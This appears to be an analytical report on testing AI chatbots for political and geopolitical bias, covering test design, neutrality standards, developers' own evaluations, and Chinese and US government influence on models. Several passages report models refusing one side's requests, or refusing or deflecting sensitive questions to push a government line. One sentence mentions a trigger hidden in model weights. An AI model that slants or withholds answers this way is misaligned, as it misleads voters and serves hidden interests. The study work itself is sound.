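Testers can also describe invented voters to a chatbot and ask which party fits each one. They write each profile so that one party is its best match according to a voting advice application such as StemWijzer. After testing many profiles for every party, they compare the chatbot's recommendations with those matches. If one party is the best match for 10% of the profiles but the chatbot recommends it to 30%, the chatbot favours that party. This test is closer than a questionnaire to what a voter would really ask. However, two voting advice applications can match the same voter to different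 parties, so a chatbot that disagrees with StemWijzer isn't always wrong. The profiles are also less realistic than real requests, because voters rarely type out their views on thirty policy statements.

Testers need to count refusals separately for each side, because a chatbot that refuses mostly when asked to argue for one side helps the other, while one that refuses every political question shows no leaning. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for about 74,000 passages on 14 topics, some for a position, some against it and some neutral. They confirmed 790 refusals, about 1% of the total. But the models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one, and three of the models accounted for most of this. Refusals also distort other scores, because a model that refuses the questions on which it would lean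 most will look more balanced than it is.

### Changes in wording, language and time

Small changes to a test can greatly change the political leaning it measures. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased*, tested leading models for the Washington Post, telling them to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with similar results. Without the word limit, the share fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%. The essay then dropped questions with a fringe answer, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. On the remaining questions, where at least 30% of each party's voters backed the answer that the test assigned to their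 side, the share was 15.8%.

That lower figure doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. When newer models rescored the answers for any sign of preference, 72.6% showed some preference for the left. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a model could mention both sides every time and still always choose the left-wing policy. But the original test's result for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, is a reason to doubt that test too. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Either Gab's efforts had little effect, or the questions and the word limit pushed models to the left.

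Amayuelas and colleagues measured how much a prompt's wording and language affect a model's apparent leaning. For each combination of model, language and topic, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a statistical classifier to tell the first two groups apart, then used it to score each neutral passage on a line between them. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in those scores as the choice of model. But 88% of all the variation was among neutral passages from the same model in the same language on the same topic, each from a differently worded prompt. Even replacing "about" with "regarding" or a similar expression moved the score roughly twice as far as changing the model.

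The researchers used one set of translations, which may account for some of the language effect. Their 16 languages did not include Dutch, but their results still make it risky to assume that a leaning measured in English also appears in Dutch.

A model's leaning can also change between the test and the election. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day from July 2024 until the American election that November. The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign. For instance, after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, the models associated Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy", though the researchers do not claim that the change of candidate caused this. Answers also changed when the user said something like "I am a Democrat",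 so a test in a blank conversation may not show the answers that a voter with a long chat history gets.

Developers also replace their models often, and operators can rewrite a system prompt at any time. A test result therefore applies only to one version with one set of instructions, and a careful tester would repeat the test shortly before the vote.

### Why there is no agreed neutral point

A tester needs a baseline to measure how far a model leans, and there are several to choose from. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether her country should raise tariffs. A chatbot that treats the parties equally would make an equally good case for each party's position. One that agrees with the national median voter would take the position in the middle of public opinion. One that agrees with experts would report that most economists think tariffs do harm. One that tries to avoid perceived slant would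 give whichever answer people on both sides find fair. These four answers could all differ, and each standard has its own difficulties.

Equal treatment requires someone to decide which positions deserve a hearing. The 30% rule in the LessWrong essay is one attempt, but a 20% or 40% rule would be just as easy to defend and would let in different questions. Equal treatment can also give a weak argument more credit than it deserves. One participant in the experiment by Stray and colleagues complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers because the participant thought the other side was wrong.

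The median voter differs between countries and over time. According to the LessWrong essay, even conservatives widely accept public healthcare in most English-speaking countries, but supporting it is a left-wing position in the United States. A model that matched the American median would probably look right-wing in Britain. It would also favour centrist parties over parties further from the centre, which is itself a leaning. Stray and colleagues object that researchers who compare models with public opinion, or with the zero point of a questionnaire, give no argument that either is neutral.

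Comparing a model's answers with expert opinion works best for questions of fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. Experts have no special authority on how to weigh cheaper goods against the survival of a steel town. And when a party rejects the expert consensus, a model whose answers match that consensus will look biased against the party.

Researchers can measure perceived slant directly, but people may see a slant in a true statement. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), the study behind the dashboard, acknowledges this and treats perception as only one of several criteria.

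Stray and colleagues propose a standard of neutrality based on approval. A neutral answer must first be one that cannot be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the answers that meet this condition, the neutral one is the one that the two sides approve of most equally. Without the first condition, a bland or unhelpful answer that everyone disliked equally could count as neutral. Ordinary answers from xAI's Grok 4.1 scored almost the same with both sides, at 0.61 and 0.60, but met the first condition on only one of the 20 issues. When GPT-5.4 wrote a short paragraph for each side, its answers scored 0.69 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives, and they came closest to the standard on 60% of the issues. The method could work in a country with many parties, but someone would have to decide which groups' approval counts.

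Buyl and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that ideological neutrality makes sense, and they decline to call any model neutral or biased. They can still compare models, because showing that one model describes supporters of the European Union more warmly than another does not require a neutral point. Many claims about foreign influence can be tested with only this kind of comparison, for instance by asking an American and a Dutch model the same questions. Testing a claim that ChatGPT is biased against a particular Dutch party also requires a neutral point.

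### The developers' own tests

Some developers now test their own models for bias. In July 2025 the White House ordered that AI from government contractors be ideologically neutral. Stray and colleagues write that companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the administration did not say how to define or measure ideological bias, so each company has chosen its own definition.

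OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 rates the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models scored no worse than 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. Charged questions produced the most bias.

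OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics. Its main score is the share of pairs in which both sides get similarly helpful answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The company separately counts refusals and answers that acknowledge the opposing view. Anthropic again included political even-handedness tests in a 2026 system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

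Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the answers, including its own, so the ratings may be biased. Anthropic also had GPT-5 rate a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. The two models differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that had not done what the user asked. Amayuelas and colleagues adapted Anthropic's method and used raters from three developers, which judged between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs even-handed. That spread is wider than the gap between Claude and GPT-5 in Anthropic's results, so small differences between models mean little. The experiment by Stray and colleagues gives the broad pattern some outside support. Its American raters also saw a larger liberal tilt in GPT and Llama than in Claude, Gemini or Grok, although most of the versions were newer.

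Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, leaving out human judgement, and failing to define "bias" and "neutral" rigorously. The charge of secrecy is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and rating instructions. But both companies train their models towards the principles they test, so a good score partly shows that the training worked by the company's own definition.

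The test conditions also differ from those in which people use chatbots. OpenAI left out web search, which many chatbots use for election questions. Anthropic scored only single replies to single prompts, and it ran Claude with its system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Both companies concentrated on American politics, so neither test shows whether a chatbot treats Dutch parties fairly, for example. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but it gives no figures. Anthropic says it did not assess other countries' politics.

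## Whether leanings follow the developer's country

A model's leaning counts as foreign influence only if it comes from abroad, and the most obvious source is the developer's home country. Researchers can give the same test to models from several countries and see whether the scores group by country.

These tests measure two kinds of leaning. A model has a geopolitical leaning if it favours a country or group of countries in world affairs, for example by taking China's side in a dispute over airspace. It has a partisan leaning if it favours a party or candidate. A model can have one without the other, so Alibaba's Qwen could always side with China against Japan and still treat the Dutch Christian Democrats and Greens alike. Most research that compares countries is about geopolitical leaning, but the worry about elections is mainly about partisan leaning.

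### Favouring the home country

Buyl and colleagues' 19 models came from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers asked each model to describe political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In the version of the study published in January 2026, Western models described figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably, while models from Arab countries described them relatively unfavourably. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. Most of the figures whom the Chinese models described more favourably were Soviet, North Korean, Russian or Chinese leaders.

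That last comparison changes both the developer's country and the language, so it can't isolate the effect of the country alone. Buyl and colleagues found that the language of the prompt mattered too, and they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than other American models were, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to Chinese policies than Alibaba's was, perhaps because Baidu aims at Chinese users and Alibaba wants customers abroad.

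The 2026 revision of *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the developer's country from that of the prompt's language by testing five Chinese models, five American ones and France's Mistral in both English and Mandarin. The researchers gave the models statements on seven US–China issues. One statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it. They also reversed each statement, so that a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), the Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all five were below zero. The American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 to +0.52. Mistral scored +0.05.

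All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. The average shift was 0.84, about the same size as the gap between Chinese and American models. Portuguese moved the scores by only 0.12, so using a language other than English does not fully explain the shift. The gap between the two countries' models was 1.50 on Taiwan and 1.18 on Xinjiang, but only 0.38 on trade and 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar, where both groups leaned towards China's position. Each issue had only one statement and its reverse, though, so different statements could change these figures considerably.

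A model can also rate its home country higher than other models do without rating it above all other countries. In March 2025, for *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. Asked about countries in English, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. In English, DeepSeek therefore had what the researchers call a relative bias towards China (a difference between models) but not an absolute bias (a preference within one model's ratings). Its ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese.

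The same study found little evidence that Western models favour leaders for being on their own side. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no more favourably than the others did. All four models rated Donald Trump negatively and Joe Biden positively. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelensky very highly while Elon Musk, whose company developed it, was publicly attacking him. The study covered only four models, one of them Chinese, so it can show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

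### How post-training changes the leaning

Bladon and Bent tested seven families of open-weight models before and after post-training to find the stage of training at which geopolitical leanings appear. Four were Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5), two were American (Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4), and one was French (Mistral 7B). In a typical scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down, killing the crew. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers ran the scenarios with all 28 pairs of eight countries, in English, French and Chinese.

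Before post-training, six of the seven models had log-odds between −0.73 and −0.15 on China in English. Bladon and Bent call this near neutral, although −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. The exception was GLM 4, at −1.47. Bladon and Bent suspect that its supposedly untuned version had already learned from post-training material. After post-training, all three Western models had moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04, while three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it.

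| Chinese model | Before post-training | After post-training | Shift | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | About 18 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | About 1.1 to 1 against China |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | About 1.2 to 1 for China |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | About 2 to 1 against China |

Qwen ended with odds of 18 to 1 in favor of China. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but Qwen started slightly against China, so the shift of 3.06 in log-odds multiplied its odds by about 21.

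Qwen's preference for China was hard to remove. When Bladon and Bent told the model to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the question of who acted more justifiably fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which is still about 4 to 1 for China. Among invented countries, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Its preference for China was far stronger against the United States and Japan (both above 4) than against Venezuela and Indonesia (around 1), so it may be as much a leaning against the West as towards China. But when Qwen explained its reasoning before writing a choice, its choices split almost evenly, so users might see little of this preference.

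The evidence that models in general shift towards their developer's side is much weaker than the evidence for Qwen. Six of the seven families did so, but a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125) if each family were equally likely to shift either way. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, still from only seven families. Qwen was the only Chinese model to end up clearly pro-China. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

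Mistral's place among the six is doubtful. In English, the two permitted answers had a combined probability of 0.04% before post-training and 9% afterwards, so the scores describe replies the model would rarely give. Bladon and Bent also counted Mistral as moving towards its developer's side because it moved against China, not because it moved towards France. In English it ended up at −1.46 on France, and it favoured France (+0.45) only when they wrote to it in French. The pattern is therefore closer to a split between China and the West than to each model supporting its own country.

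Even for Qwen, the experiment does not show that anyone at Alibaba wanted a pro-China model. Training it to be more helpful, or to refuse different things, could have changed its leanings toward different countries as a side effect. The untuned model may also have already had a preference that this kind of question did not bring out.

### Models that favour another country

Several studies found models leaning towards a country other than their developer's. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues gave four models a neutral description of a historical event and two national accounts of it. The models could choose either account, call both equally correct or reject both. GigaChat-Max, from Russia's Sberbank, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time and over the Chinese one 71% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account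 over the Chinese one 81% of the time. Qwen 2.5 chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21% of the time, and called them equally correct 38% of the time. The US–China results come from just 14 events, each tested three times.

The user's instructions had a much larger effect than the developer's country. When Salnikov and colleagues told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account over the American one more than 90% of the time.

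Refusals did not follow the developer's country either. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, swapping the nationalities of the user and the target. The researchers expected each group to protect its own side. Instead, both groups were slightly more likely to help take power from people on the American side than from people on the Chinese side, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. The researchers detected no difference between the two groups of models. The requests mostly concerned matters such as jobs, status and money rather than foreign policy.

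Chinese models' answers about broader social values look more American than Chinese. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two questionnaires about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese reduced the resemblance to Americans only slightly. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) likewise found DeepSeek's models closer to American than to Chinese culture. Models also favor American answers when a question doesn't name a place but the answer depends on one. In *Location Not Found* (2026), 32 models, several of them Chinese or French, gave the American answer to such questions 50% of the time on average, although it made up only 26% of the answers in the test data.

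Models can fail to match their home population in other directions too. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with survey respondents from several countries, and each model matched some other population better than the one closest to its own origin. Google's Gemma, for instance, matched Chinese respondents slightly better than American ones.

### How these results can all hold

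Separating absolute from relative bias resolves much of the conflict between the findings. Developers in different countries train on a lot of the same text, much of it in English. DeepSeek has said that it took training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web in which 46% of documents are in English and less than 6% in Chinese, according to Chang and colleagues. A model trained on such text could easily pick up American assumptions, whoever built it. Chinese text, content rules and post-training could make a Chinese model more favourable to China than an American model is, but still less favourable than the Chinese public is. This explanation fits most of the findings, but no experiment has tested all of it.

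A model's leanings also depend on the subject. Guey and colleagues found the largest gaps on Taiwan and Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has firm positions and Chinese developers have strong reasons to avoid offending it. Questionnaires about fairness or family life mostly don't cover those subjects. A Chinese model can therefore give American-sounding answers about divorce and still lean toward the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

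Some of the remaining differences probably come from the form of the question and the version of the model. When Bladon and Bent made a small version of Qwen 2.5 choose between two countries, it favoured China by 18 to 1. Salnikov and colleagues gave a version about ten times larger an American and a Chinese account, with the option of calling both equally correct, and it chose the American one more often than the Chinese one. DeepSeek gave Taiwan one of its best ratings in March 2025, while a newer DeepSeek model was the most pro-China of the 11 models that Guey and colleagues tested. A model could also rate Taiwan highly and still describe an American promise to defend it as destabilising.

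Leanings that vary with the language of the prompt are harder to attribute to the developer's country. A Chinese voter abroad who writes to ChatGPT in Mandarin may get a more pro-China answer than an English speaker would, even though an American company built the model. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on contradictory information in different languages. It found some evidence that Chinese models favoured information in Chinese and Western models favoured information in English, but both groups tended to favour Chinese and discount Russian.

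There is fairly good evidence that the developer's country affects the geopolitical leaning of Chinese models on questions about China, but only weak evidence that models in general support the country where they were built. Neither finding is much evidence of how a model would treat a Dutch or Swiss party.

### Favouring a party in another country's election

Peng and colleagues offer some direct evidence on whether a model's partisan leaning follows its developer's country. They put questions about American politics to 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. Most leaned somewhat towards the Democrats, but the study found no statistically significant association between a model's region and its partisan leaning. On a scale from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic), Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM 2.5 both scored 1.00. The most Republican-leaning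 were two of Google's Gemma 2 models, at −0.39 and −0.37, and Zhipu's GLM 4, at −0.33.

The study could have missed a modest regional difference because it had only five European models and two from the Middle East, which the researchers combined with the Chinese ones. On average, the models also gave usable answers only 66% of the time. However, models from China and the Middle East were less likely than American ones to fall into the groups that showed strong concern about discrimination, climate change or misinformation. A voter might notice that difference in emphasis, but it doesn't amount to support for a party.

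The Swiss evidence is stronger because it covers more parties and a country that built none of the models. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel the 2023 questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. One question was whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All 66 models fell close together, to the left of the parliamentary average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

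The developer's country did not help predict where a model fell within that area (p = 0.872). Along the main left–right line, the 66 models were closer together than the members of most parties. A Swiss voter who switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek or Mistral would probably have got much the same tilt. Barmettler warns that the test could miss small effects. It also used only German and excluded models that refused too many questions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But any large difference between Chinese and American models should have shown up.

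The tilt to the left did not appear when Barmettler gave eight leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and made them vote yes or no. Most models agreed most often with parties of the centre or centre-right. America's Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and France's Mistral on 83%, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. So the apparent preference for left-wing parties may partly reflect the kind of questions used in questionnaires.

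These results do not rule out foreign influence in the broad sense, since a chatbot that moved Swiss voters to the left would still be a foreign firm's product. But a leaning that American, Chinese and French models share is poor evidence that any one of those countries is exporting its own politics, and it gives a Swiss regulator little partisan reason to prefer one foreign supplier to another. Barmettler's test did not include a Swiss model, so it cannot show whether one would do better.

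A model's geopolitical leaning could still help a party where voters disagree about foreign policy. Taiwan is the clearest case, since its main parties disagree about how to deal with China and the gap between Chinese and American models is widest on questions about Taiwan. A model that described closer ties with Beijing more favourably could help one side without expressing a view on the parties. Something similar might happen in Europe, with parties that disagree about arms for Ukraine or tariffs on Chinese cars. Guey and colleagues asked about Taiwan's defence, not its parties, so their results make this effect plausible but don't show that it happens. A direct test would give Chinese and American models the same Taiwanese voter profiles, in the language those voters use, and compare the parties they recommend.

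## Control of a developer by its government or owner

Models from one country can share a leaning because their developers used similar training text, without anyone intending it. But a government or owner can also tell a developer how its model should answer. China has put its instructions into law. The United States relies more on purchasing and political pressure, and a private owner can change a chatbot's instructions without a law.

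### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and several ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures require companies to "uphold core socialist values", the Communist Party's name for twelve values including prosperity, patriotism and friendship. They also forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, but the big developers want customers there and often release the same model abroad.

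For the details, companies can turn to a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from Georgetown University, lists 31 risks that a model's answers should avoid. Eight of them count as violations of core socialist values, including subversion of state power and harm to the national image. The standard asks a company to do roughly the following:

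1. Sample every source of training data, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. Keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week.
3. Write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks and every language the service supports. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the risks.
4. Write at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse.

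The company must also register the service with the regulator before opening it to the public. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank focused on Asia.

The 90% rule applies to what the model writes before any filter removes or replaces it, so a company can't comply just by putting a filter on its website. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and the effects of that training stay in the weights when someone in another country downloads them. The questions that a model must not refuse include some about China's system, image and history. A model that refused them all would fail, so developers have a reason to teach it approved answers instead.

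It is unclear how strictly regulators apply these rules. CSET doubts that they can enforce the toughest parts while Chinese firms compete so fiercely. The firms also have some say over the rules, since DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention foreign elections, parties or candidates. The rule against harming China's national interest might cover an answer about a European politician who wants tariffs on Chinese cars, but the standard does not require a company to help that politician's opponent.

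### What tests of Chinese models found

The difference between Chinese models and others depends on how sensitive the subject is, which suggests that government rules contribute to it, even if training on more Chinese text does too. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models' answers to 145 political questions. According to CEIAS's summary, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or a different market can't fully explain it.

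The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed, on average, with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. By this measure, a British voter who wrote to Kimi in English would seldom encounter the party's views.

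CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but CAISI looked only for Chinese government talking points, so an American model could have repeated US government talking points without affecting its score.

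*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 report, covers subjects closer to European voters. When the service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine, China's official talking points made up about 80% of the answer, although the question had not mentioned China. DeepSeek would not answer when asked whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. Asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it described good relations and left out the ministry's criticism. In an answer about the Donbas, it used "we" for the Chinese side.

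The service concludes that Beijing aims to instil a distorted view of the world in Western publics. Its examples fit that conclusion, but a model trained on many Chinese foreign ministry press conferences might write the same sentences even if nobody in Beijing was trying to influence Estonians. Part of the service's job is to warn about foreign threats, and it does not say how many questions it asked, so the answers it published may be among the worst. None of those answers concerns an Estonian political party.

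*Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) tested five Chinese chatbots on ten false claims from pro-China sources. In English, the chatbots repeated the claim 40% of the time, corrected it 40% of the time and gave no real answer 20% of the time. The 60% in the title counts the non-answers as failures, though they spread nothing false. The comparison with Western chatbots is weak because the audit tested them on only two of the ten claims. NewsGuard, an American company that sells data on false claims, also has a commercial interest in finding chatbots that spread them.

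NewsGuard's newer audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Refusals by the Chinese chatbots accounted for most of the gap, so the two groups may have been much closer in how often they repeated a falsehood.

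In one claim from the 2025 audit, pro-China sources alleged that Taiwan's authorities were deliberately not notifying voters of upcoming recall elections for lawmakers friendly to China. Tencent's Yuanbao repeated this in English and accused the governing Democratic Progressive Party of manipulating the result. Alibaba's Qwen told users in Mandarin that there had been no unified notice. A Taiwanese voter who believed either answer could have thought worse of the governing party. This is the closest any of these tests comes to a Chinese model taking sides in an election outside mainland China. But Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory. NewsGuard also found no instruction to spread the claim, and the chatbots may just have picked it up because it was already circulating.

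#### Answers about other countries' politics

CEIAS tested whether the Chinese rules also affect answers about countries with no connection to the Taiwan or Xinjiang issues. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. The subjects ranged from food to elections and political opposition. Claude then scored how far material about China had displaced the answer. On the ten worst-affected topics, displacement was substantial in 24% of the English answers and 59% of the Mandarin ones. The topic triggered the displacement, whether or not the country was friendly to Beijing. On political opposition, Kimi K2.5 failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 19%.

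When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi soon turned to what China was doing "under the leadership of the Communist Party". A voter would probably find this answer more useless than persuasive. A chatbot that regularly fails to describe opposition parties might help whoever is in power, though the study did not test that.

CEIAS found that Kimi inserted Chinese material into 41% of its English answers on the most sensitive topics, which seems to conflict with CAISI's 7%, but the two tests used different versions of Kimi and counted different things. An answer can bring in Chinese material while agreeing with few of the talking points on CAISI's list. CEIAS also asked each question only once and reached the models through OpenRouter, where the companies hosting them may add their own system prompts.

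The newest Chinese models differ in how they answer sensitive questions about China. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of such questions to current models for Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions, as one would expect if regulators penalise needless refusals. Telling the models they were working for a US company generally made them less favourable to China, so a foreign operator can reduce this pro-China leaning with one line in the system prompt.

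### Chinese models and American candidates

An American voter is more likely to ask a chatbot about a Senate candidate than about Xinjiang. For *How China Might Target US Midterms*, Cook (2026) looked for tests of how Chinese models answer questions about American politics and found very few just before the November 2026 midterms. Cook describes one in which a European research group put 20 polling-style questions to five American and two Chinese models. The partisan results were mixed, and the Chinese models did not differ sharply from the American ones. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six chatbots, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but its questions covered voting procedures and disputed claims, not the merits of candidates.

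Cook thinks Beijing cares less about which party controls Congress than about individual critics, such as Dan Sullivan, an Alaska senator who was running for re-election and chaired a congressional commission on human rights in China. A model could treat Republicans and Democrats alike and still describe Sullivan unfairly. Twenty questions about party preferences would probably not reveal the kind of slant that worries Cook, so a tester would have to ask identical questions about Sullivan and his opponent.

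China has targeted individual candidates on social media, which is different from altering an AI model. In 2024, X accounts linked to the Chinese state accused Michael McCaul, a Texas congressman who supports arms sales to Taiwan, of insider trading, according to DFRLab's *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024). The evidence for 2026 is less clear. Cook found no public reports of Chinese activity aimed at the midterms, but two people familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that China had been active online around the elections (*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, 2026).

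A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that China is deliberately spreading open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. The report recommends building an American alternative, and its claim about China helps justify that policy. The claim is about dependence, not elections. Cook connects the two in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, by raising the possibility of "future activation" of Chinese models around elections.

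An order from Beijing could quickly change the answers in DeepSeek's own app, because the company runs it. It could not change the copies of the model that American firms have already downloaded, unless those firms installed a newer version or the developer had hidden a trigger in the weights beforehand.

The Chinese government clearly intends to control models' answers about China, and it wants Chinese models to spread, but nobody has shown that it has used one to affect a foreign election. There is a little evidence against a general plan to do so. Researchers at the China Media Project extracted guidelines from Alibaba's Qwen3 that called for positive answers about China but neutral ones about the United States, Kenya and Belgium.

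### What the American government can do

Erikson worries about the United States because American companies have to obey American law wherever their users live. If the US government required OpenAI to change how ChatGPT discusses politics, and OpenAI used the same model everywhere, the change would reach Dutch and Canadian voters too. Erikson presents this as a possibility and gives no case in which the government has done it to affect a foreign election.

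Congress could pass a law on what models may say. The president can't normally order a private company to change its product, but can tell federal agencies which products to buy, and few developers want to lose the government as a customer. Officials can also apply pressure informally, since developers depend on government decisions about much else, including export rules.

The administration has already used executive orders and federal buying power to try to move models away from what it calls "woke" ideology, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025). The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that two Trump advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, pushed for such rules, and argues that in practice the rules would steer models towards the advisers' own politics. Developers responded by tuning their models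 against tests of neutrality, as Stray and colleagues described.

These measures had domestic aims, but a company that retunes a model for buyers in Washington may well sell the same version abroad, where parties also disagree about race, gender and climate. The answers a Dutch voter gets could then change because of an American political dispute. That would be foreign influence in the broad sense, and it would start with a government, though one that did not intend to affect a Dutch election. Showing that this has happened would require comparing a model's answers to Dutch questions before and after the retuning.

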